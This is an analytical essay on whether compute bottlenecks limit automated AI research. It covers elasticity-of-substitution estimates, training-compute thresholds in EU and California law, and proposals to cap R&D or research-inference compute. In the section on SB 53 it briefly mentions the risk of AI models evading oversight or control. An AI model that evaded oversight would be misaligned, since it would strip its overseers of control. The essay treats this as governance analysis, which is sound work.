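Labour and experiments are substitutes if a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. For example, careful researchers might design one good experiment where hasty ones would run ten. The two are complements if each is of little use without the other. If every idea needs a full test, extra researchers mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

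The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes and below 1 they are complements. At 0 they are perfect complements, and extra labour without extra experiments adds nothing. The formula is:

F(E, L) = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

γ is the weight of experiments in research. When σ is exactly 1, F becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. More labour then always helps, but with diminishing returns. If γ is 0.5, doubling the labour raises research effort by about 40%.

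The table uses the formula, with λ set to 1, to calculate how many times faster research goes when a company adds labour but keeps its experiment compute the same. The company starts with experiments and labour in balance and equally weighted.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | −∞ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
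| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | No ceiling |

Excluding the row for perfect complements, the values in the table differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but range from about 5 to 330 with a thousand times the labour.

Whitfill and Wu also derive when software progress would accelerate without limit on a fixed stock of chips. If labour and experiments are substitutes, this happens when φ + λ > 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case the condition is stricter: φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1. If labour and experiments are complements, φ itself must exceed 1, which would mean that a fixed team of humans could cause unlimited acceleration without any help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. Complementarity would therefore probably prevent unlimited acceleration, but it would still allow a large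 speed-up before research reached its ceiling.

### What AI companies have bought

A company's purchases give some indication of σ. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace employees with compute will buy more compute per employee. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a 1% rise in the ratio of wages to compute prices raises compute per employee by about σ%.

They estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from the data firm PitchBook. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. The price of compute was the cost of renting GPUs, adjusted for their speed.

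Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ was 2.58. At that value, a shortage of experiments would hardly slow a large AI workforce.

But models also grew enormously over the decade, and a company may need to run experiments nearly as large as its next model to learn much about it. Whitfill and Wu therefore made another estimate, in which they measured the input to research as the number of near-frontier experiments, or experiment compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet wages still took a shrinking share of the research budget. Companies probably couldn't easily replace the experiments with more researchers. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable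 from 0, the value for perfect complements.

The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, the ratio the press reported for OpenAI in 2024. The near-frontier estimate controls for training compute, which leaves no separate variation in research compute. That estimate of σ therefore depends entirely on changes in staff numbers, and the staff data do not separate researchers from other employees.

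The higher estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies that research labor and compute are complements.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these findings inconclusive, and Whitfill and Wu are two of its nine authors. The paper also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That would make the ratio of research to training compute nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in this ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

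### Do experiments have to be large?

Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments teach a company what it needs to know about large models. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers can already make some predictions about large training runs from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute and fairly small ones at low compute, so a company that tested it only at small scale would have underrated it. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues cite work that found pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but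 only 1.5-fold at small scale.

Better software can ease the shortage of compute for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. But the company can also train a better model with the same chips, and if experiments have to keep up with that model, the number it can run does not change.

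Forethought argues that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is probably the best evidence that experiments don't tightly limit progress, but it is not conclusive. Compute and software grew together, and Chan and colleagues point out that some gains credited to software may have depended on the rising compute.

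### How high is the ceiling?

Forethought begins with economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The estimate for American manufacturing, about −0.4, implies that software progress with the same chips could never be more than about six times as fast as it is today. At ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make it about 30 times as fast.

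Forethought thinks these ceilings are too low for AI research. Economists estimated ρ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could raise that ratio by several powers of ten. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods give higher values of ρ, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whatever has become plentiful, and fast AI systems might reorganise in days or weeks. A company could also concentrate on ways to improve AI that may need few large experiments, such as building better tools around an existing model.

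These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they do not establish a particular higher one. Extrapolating so far is a problem for any value of ρ. Forethought's own range, between −0.2 and 0, rests largely on its judgement that a ceiling below about 30 is implausible. That judgement was informed by discussions with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping unpromising ones early.

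Other researchers sounded less optimistic. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies about a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Progress could still speed up a lot, because in the formula 900 times the labour gives about a tenfold speed-up even at ρ = −0.2.

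Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. It also suggests that the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 matters little until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. The table doesn't really support this. With a thousand times the labour, research goes about 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0, a large difference for anyone deciding whether to cap inference.

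Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* is more sceptical. It argues that because compute limits the number of experiments, AI researchers are worth running only if their ideas are better than the best human's. Otherwise, a company would do better to test the human's ideas first. This goes too far, because agents also write code and monitor training runs, which leaves people more time to think. But the argument suggests that where experiments are scarce, one model with excellent judgement about what to test could be worth more than many copies of an ordinary one.

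### The slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post, compares three imaginary AI companies that use the same total amount of compute but have very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies today | Level of the world's 100 best |
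| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in a calendar year. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, despite having the same compute. The post guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's output in at most a tenth of its year. It argues that if losing that much labour slows a company tenfold, gaining at least as much should speed it up by a similar factor. The post's best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speed-up of about 20 times.

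The post allows for duplicated work in large teams by raising the ratio of staff numbers to a power, λ. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff. With λ at 0.7 for SlowCorp and 0.3 for AutomatedCorp, the difference in staff cuts SlowCorp's research output to roughly a third of NormalCorp's and roughly triples AutomatedCorp's.

The argument is weakest in assuming that cutting labour and adding labour have symmetric effects. Under the formula with σ at 0.71, cutting labour to a hundredth makes research 26 times slower, but a hundredfold increase makes it only 3.9 times faster. SlowCorp could therefore be much slower even if AutomatedCorp were only a little faster. The post compares this to growing wheat, where losing most of the water ruins the crop but a hundred times as much water hardly helps. It argues that AI research is probably not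 like this. The compute available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012, so it would be a coincidence if labour and compute were in balance today.

A commenter on the post objected that raw compute is the wrong measure, since the number of near-frontier experiments did not grow in the same way. One reply was that AutomatedCorp could choose a lower frontier by aiming for training runs of about 10^25 FLOP, perhaps a thousandth of the largest it could run, and doing many experiments close to that size. This would sacrifice a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which much faster research might soon make up. But this works only if models of that size are good enough to learn from. Someone asked in another comment whether anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, a much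 smaller model from 2019.

The thought experiment is a good argument against the view that extra labour would do nothing. Its estimate of 20 is much weaker, because it depends on readers' intuitions about hypothetical companies.

### Are the returns high enough for an explosion?

An explosion also requires high enough returns to research effort. Economists measure these returns with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In the formula above, r equals λ ÷ (1 − φ). Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three fields of AI research. They calculate that if AI research were fully automated, r stayed at these levels and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

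That calculation leaves out experiments. In the Cobb-Douglas case, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion amounts to (1 − γ) × r > 1. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, γ is the share that goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a γ of roughly two-thirds. In that case r would have to exceed 3. The estimates are only 1.2 to 1.9, so each round of improvements would produce less extra research than the next round needed, and progress would slow down.

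If better software raises the productivity of experiment compute as much as that of labour, both inputs grow together and the penalty disappears. This fits Forethought's view that experiments come to need less compute, and may be why Forethought considers returns comfortably high enough in the Cobb-Douglas case. The argument again depends on whether small experiments are informative.

Even if experiments are left out, whether automated research leads to an intelligence explosion is a close call. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats inference compute as the automated workforce and deliberately omits experiment compute. In this model, an explosion happens only if AI both takes over a growing share of research tasks and does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it has already taken over. If only the share grows, the company spreads the same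 compute over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the growing share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough for an explosion. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulated draws, though Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability that one will happen. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

Cunningham and colleagues use more recent evidence, including reports of how much AI helps engineers. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that it has been increasing. They describe the calculation as rough, and two of them conclude in a METR note (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.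 They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why a million researchers can't all work at once

Extra copies could also become less useful for reasons other than a shortage of experiments. The formula uses a fixed λ, so doubling research effort always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there are already. Chan and colleagues' calculation uses a λ of 1.4, so doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed, which is hard to believe of a workforce in the millions.

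Trammell argues that no fixed λ can hold at such numbers. In his example, engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity have to find possible improvements, install and test them, and then use what they learned in the next round. No number of engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes.

Extra chips let a company run more AI experiments side by side, but they do not shorten an experiment made up of sequential steps, because many computations must wait for earlier ones. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. In Trammell's model, a company's effective research input is the smaller of the research effort it has and the amount of effort it can divide up, coordinate and recombine with its existing tools, which he calls parallelization technology.

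Better tools for coordinating AI agents, such as Anthropic's agent teams, raise the number of copies that can usefully work together on one project. Replacing people with AI might also bring a large one-time jump, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and context. After that, the result depends on how fast the coordination tools improve. If they keep pace with the growth in research effort, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes later. If they improve more slowly still, automation might raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

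This coordination problem already arises in some systems. *Agon* (2026) describes a research system that generates ideas, proposals, experiments and papers, with many projects under way at each stage. The system has to decide which projects to advance, which need criticism and which to stop. A wrong decision could waste the work of many copies.

Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. At some size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and see how far that point moved. He says the question has barely been studied.

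### What a cap would have to cover

If labour is the scarce input, a cap on research inference would slow AI research directly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version of this case in which better models and the compute to run them are strong complements, so slow growth in inference compute would reduce the contribution of better models to research.

If experiments are scarce, the same cap would mostly remove AI copies that the company could spare. The company could use the freed chips for experiments, so the cap would have to cover experiment compute as well.

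The size of the cap matters too. Holding AI labour to a few times the human workforce would slow research under every assumption in the table except perfect complements. A cap of a thousand times the human workforce would matter much less if σ were about 0.7, because research would be close to its ceiling. If σ were 0.83, research would be only about a third of the way to its ceiling, so even that cap could hold back progress. In August, OpenAI's agents worked about three days for every human day, and an agent's day is probably worth less than a researcher's, so the company is likely still well within the range where extra labour speeds up research.

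Because σ is so uncertain, a limit on all capabilities R&D compute is safer than a limit on research inference alone. It would slow research whether labour or experiments were the bottleneck, and a company could not escape it by moving chips from inference to experiments. However, it is a much broader intervention, because it would also restrict experiments that people design and run themselves.

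Company data could show whether the narrower limit would be enough. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report on bottlenecks. They also say that better estimates of r need data on how companies divide their R&D spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

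## Why do training-compute thresholds not cover this?

No law in force limits capabilities R&D compute or research inference. The main laws on advanced AI rely on a threshold for training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. A company that crosses the threshold takes on duties such as testing and reporting, but it can then run the model as much as it likes for its own research.

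### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest training-compute threshold for advanced models. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The company must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The Commission can impose the same duties for a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant them.

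California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

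President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, above which developers had to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. Its rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies added a cluster-size threshold of 10^20 operations a second "for training AI" (Federal Register, 2023). A cluster of that size has about 100,000 H100s, which could run agents doing the work of some 300,000 people on the earlier estimate, but the order mentioned only its use for training.

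President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has no training-compute threshold. Officials use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models it covers. Developers take part voluntarily, and nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing.

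| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Main duties above it | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports | Reports to the federal government |
| Inference that counts towards it | Generating private training data | Probably rollouts, since reinforcement learning counts | Not specified |
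| Rules on the company's own use of the model | Unclear for models used only in research | Large developers report on catastrophic risk | None |
| Limit on the amount of inference | None | None | None |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU Act, Executive Order 14110 and a planned British code of practice, and labels all three "Silent" on inference. The label is correct in that none of them bases a duty on the amount of inference, but it is too strong for the EU, where some inference counts as training. The paper's table also leaves out SB 53, which has explicit rules on internal use.

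### Running a model adds nothing to its total

A training-compute threshold counts only the computation used to make a model, which can leave out a large amount. Suppose a company trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP and then runs it on the 100,000 H100-equivalents from the earlier example. At 10 million tokens a second and 300 billion FLOP per token, a year of output takes nearly another 10^26 FLOP, but the total counted toward the threshold stays the same.

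Many of the duties also begin only when a company releases a model. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own researchers use. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Ord concludes that companies could make their leading models much more intelligent without anyone outside the company knowing.

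The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) narrow this gap a little. They treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An agent that keeps a commercial chatbot running might qualify. It is much less clear that an agent designing the next model would, and the Commission says such questions need case-by-case assessment.

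SB 53 comes closest to covering research inference. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without human supervision or evades control. A doubling of a company's research pace by its agents would not count on its own.

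### The inference that does count

The EU counts training compute most broadly. As a general rule, the European Commission expects companies to include all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, including inference that generates private training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. Ord reads the EU AI Act as covering inference during training in general, which would include the rollouts used in reinforcement learning.

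When companies add up a model's training compute, they need not count the computation used to generate publicly available synthetic data, which they may be unable to tell apart from other public data. They also need not count the testing of a finished model or, if a small model learns from a larger one's answers, the larger model's training.

Another exclusion covers computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. The Commission wrote this in July 2025, when people still drew most of the lessons from experiments. An agent might now run the experiments, draw the lessons and change the training code itself. A company could then find it harder to rely on the exclusion, and the general rule might cover some research inference. The guidelines do not address this case and are not binding.

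Even if the Commission decided to count research inference, little would change for the leading companies. Their main models are already above 10^25 FLOP, so a higher total would trigger no new duties.

### Most R&D compute never reaches a final training run

Training-compute thresholds leave out exploratory research, which takes up much of a company's R&D compute. Epoch AI estimated in a 2025 analysis of OpenAI's spending that only a tenth of the company's R&D compute went to final training runs in 2024.

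Press reports, based on documents that OpenAI showed investors, put the company's training compute at $3 billion and its research compute at $1 billion. The research figure was a cost spread over several years, and Epoch AI interpreted it as $2 billion spent in 2024. Epoch AI compared the resulting $5 billion total with its own estimate of about $500 million for the final training runs of OpenAI's models.

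Most of the $500 million was for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, the low ends give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Even at the high ends, final runs would have accounted for only about a quarter of R&D compute spending.

OpenAI is no longer the only company with such an estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses stock-market filings to estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. MiniMax's figure falls to about 12% without one video model, whose training cost is very uncertain.

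These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations because, as Denain and Wu point out, chips sit idle more often during experiments. The estimates also cover periods that ended by late 2025, before the surge in research agents. The share going to final runs at OpenAI may have fallen since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while the company's R&D compute spending was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

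The rest of the money pays for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that companies never release. Research agents do much of their work in this part of the budget, where a threshold has little effect. Fifty experiments of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each add up to 10^26, but none of them reaches even the EU's threshold.

### Extra inference can replace some training

A threshold is useful only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. Extra inference makes it a worse guide, because a model can often do better on a task by reasoning for longer or making several attempts.

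The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Ord describes, is an extreme case. Without searching through possible moves, its network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional player. When the same network guided a search, which meant running it thousands of times, the rating rose to 5,185, far above any human. Go is especially well suited to search because its rules determine who has won.

For language models, Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pretraining compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27. This assumes that each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to between five and six times more training compute. At the low end of the range, where each tenfold increase is equivalent to only three times more, the model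 would match one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but just below California's.

The gains from extra inference often stop after it has increased by a few powers of ten, and Ord thinks extending them further takes substantial research. The gains are largest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Much of the work of research agents is programming, so they should benefit more than most. A company could also save the heaviest inference for a few important decisions, such as which experiments to run, because using it for everything would greatly reduce the number of agent copies the company could run.

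Extra inference is also harder to regulate than other ways around a threshold. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists three more: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model that is already trained. All three start from trained weights, so a regulator can add the earlier training compute to the total, as the Commission does for some kinds of reuse. Extra inference adds no training compute, so this method doesn't capture it. It can also be spread over many sites, so regulators who watch only the largest data centres would miss much of it.

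Ord suggests two fixes. A law could set a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models that have been further trained to make good use of heavy inference. Or regulators could test what models can do when given a large amount of inference compute. The EU could adopt such tests under its existing powers, and its code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account. Ord thinks California could not adopt them under SB 53 as it stands. These changes would bring more models under scrutiny but would not limit how many copies a company runs for research.

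### The case for thresholds

Lawmakers did not design these thresholds to control AI research. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends them as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and the high cost of large runs keeps universities and small companies out of scope. The article considers including inference, but concludes that this may be impractical because developers rarely publish the necessary data. Ord also sees no need to abandon thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute.

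There is a good case for using training-compute thresholds to decide whom to regulate. The companies with the most capable research agents are mostly the ones that train the largest models, so a threshold already identifies most of the companies that a rule on research inference would need to cover. But a threshold depends on honest reporting, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that neither the EU nor the US has had an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

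A threshold can also act as a limit if the law bans training runs above it, as a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, would. Such a ban would stop a company from putting all its chips into one very large run. If OpenAI had used its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for a single run lasting 100 days, at 30% of their peak speed, the run would have taken about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have capped the run at about a fortieth of that.

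However, a fixed limit becomes looser as software improves. The law-journal article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model as good as one that would have taken 16 times as much compute at the start. If research agents doubled the pace of these improvements, it would be 256 times as much.

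Lawmakers could lower the threshold to compensate. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold through secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

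## What exactly could a cap limit?

Training-compute thresholds do not restrict research inference, so anyone who wants to slow automated AI research has to limit something else. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would limit the speed of a single AI system, the share or amount of compute that a company spends on research, the number of agents or tokens, or all AI computing at once. The most important difference is whether they limit experiments as well as research agents. Nobody knows whether experiments or agents hold back progress more, and a company can move chips from one to the other.

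Some proposals limit something other than compute. Waiting periods restrict which models may do research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help, but less than other ways of pacing.

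### A speed limit on each AI system

Anthony Aguirre, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposed two limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). Countries that host AI systems would ban any output that took more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and any system that computes its outputs at more than 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments could adjust both figures later. Aguirre wanted to prevent runaway superintelligence, which is a narrower aim than slowing a company's research in general.

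He equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, so the speed limit is about 100,000 H100s. On the earlier estimate, that many chips could run agents doing the work of about 300,000 people. He also equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 100 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip, which would make the limit 10,000 B200s. Epoch AI counts a chip of that generation as only about 2.5 H100s, which would make the limit 40,000, so a law would have to specify the conversion rate.

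Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* starts its definitions from a single output, such as a line of code. The output's "compute causal graph" contains every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different, including the forward passes that produced the line, the training of the model and the preparation of its data. If another AI model produced some of the input, the computations behind that input also count, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. A computation must be counted unless there is a clear reason to think the output is independent of it. The total is the output compute, to which the 10^27 limit applies. The "inference compute rate" is the compute added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. For a single model running steadily, it is roughly the speed of the cluster.

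A loosely linked fleet of research agents would usually count as one system, because agents that read one another's messages or build on the same code can change what the others write next, however slow the connection between them. Groups that share nothing count separately, and each could use 100,000 H100s. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have been enough for 17 such groups. The company could benefit from the work of all 17 and arguably still keep them separate if a research manager read each group's results and wrote fresh instructions for the others, because a significant human contribution ends the tally.

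If the rule is taken literally, the rate also jumps whenever one group reads another's work. Suppose a group spends a day on 100 H100s preparing a file, which takes up to about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. If an agent elsewhere reads the file and replies within ten seconds, all of that compute enters the reply's causal graph at once, and the rate is more than eight times the limit. A workable rule would have to average the rate over days or weeks.

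The two limits together restrict a linked fleet more than the speed limit alone. A fleet running at 10^20 FLOP/s reaches the 10^27 FLOP limit in just under four months, or sooner once the model's training is counted, and then cannot lawfully continue until a person makes a significant change to its input. Experiments also count if an agent launches them and reads the results, since the results affect what it writes next. But if people read the results and choose the next experiment, most of that compute doesn't count, so in practice the speed limit applies mainly to running models.

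Aguirre would enforce the limits through hardware. Clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more would need regular permission from a remote controller, and each chip could carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster. Limiting connections suits training, which needs very fast links between chips. But research agents exchange text, which can travel over any network, so connection limits would do little to stop several clusters from working together.

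### A cap on the share of compute for capabilities R&D

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting what a company does with its compute. Its main example caps the share used for capabilities R&D at 15%. A company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and add up the GPU-hours, after converting different chips to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. An outside auditor would check the result.

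Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Experiments, data generation, training and the research inference behind them all go into one total. In their illustration, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities R&D, plus 2% in customer inference that it later trains on. Pacing cuts this share from 66% to 20%. The rest of customer inference rises from 19% to 51%, and R&D with little effect on capabilities rises from 4% to 11%.

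A cap like this depends heavily on the definition of capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. They would exempt some safety and product work, to let companies use spare compute to improve safety and to let outside access spread both power and information about what models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

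Experiments belong under the cap for another reason. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying only training runs would let software improvements pile up unused. Other companies or countries could steal the improvements in the meantime, and progress could come in a burst when training resumed.

The main weakness of a percentage cap is that the compute it allows grows with the company's total compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of such agreements, assumes that compute doubles every six months, which matches OpenAI's fourfold yearly growth. At that rate, a company that cut capabilities R&D from 64% of its compute to 15% would have as many research chips as before in a little over a year. The model also assumes that doubling the pace of progress at a given level of capability takes four times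 the research compute, so that pace would still double every year under a fixed percentage.

A company could also raise its research allowance by growing the rest of its business. Under a 15% cap, every 100 chips it adds for customers allow it to add about 18 for research. Larsen and Dean list idle chips as a separate category. If these count towards the total, a company could also enlarge its research allowance by buying old chips cheaply and leaving them switched off.

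### Floors for customers and safety research

A government could instead require companies to use most of their compute for things other than making models more capable. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) requires American AI companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on customer inference and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves about 5% for capabilities work, including training runs, experiments and research agents.

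Each floor needs its own kind of enforcement. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check that the 70% really serves customers. The companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on data saved from serving customers. Otherwise, a company could pay a friendly customer to generate its training data and count the work as customer inference.

For the 25%, the auditors would mainly check that the work is public, so they wouldn't have to judge whether each project is really about safety. The company would publish its results and most of its code, with exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. If it used this compute for capabilities research, it would be paying for work that also benefits its competitors. The company could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. The floor would start at 5%, low enough to tolerate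 even if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and rise once the rules seem to work. The proposal assumes that 25% spent on safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly, so the real allowance for capabilities is about 10%.

A safety floor would not necessarily slow research on its own. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which the extra safety compute can come from customers or from capabilities research. If it comes from customers, each level of capability arrives on the same date as it would without the floor. Gan finds that this could still be worthwhile, with the extra safety research lowering the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51% in the model. But a government that wants to slow progress would need the customer floor too, or a safety floor so high that it cut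 into research.

The two floors add up to 95%, leaving 5% for other uses. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, 7% of the compute is idle even after pacing, and 11% goes to monitoring for misuse. The floors therefore make sense only as shares of compute in use, and a regulator would have to decide whether monitoring counts as customer inference, safety work or neither.

A customer floor of 100% would amount to a pause, because any chips not serving customers would have to sit idle and the company could not train anything new. But it could generate training data before the rule took effect, and its staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

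### A hard cap with a tax below it

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero proposes limiting the amount of R&D compute instead of its share. Each company could use only a fixed number of FLOP a year for R&D, including failed runs. A progressive tax would apply to R&D compute just below that cap, and a separate limit on each training run would stop a company from using its whole allowance on one very large model. Calero is not certain a slowdown will ever be desirable and leaves the level of the cap open.

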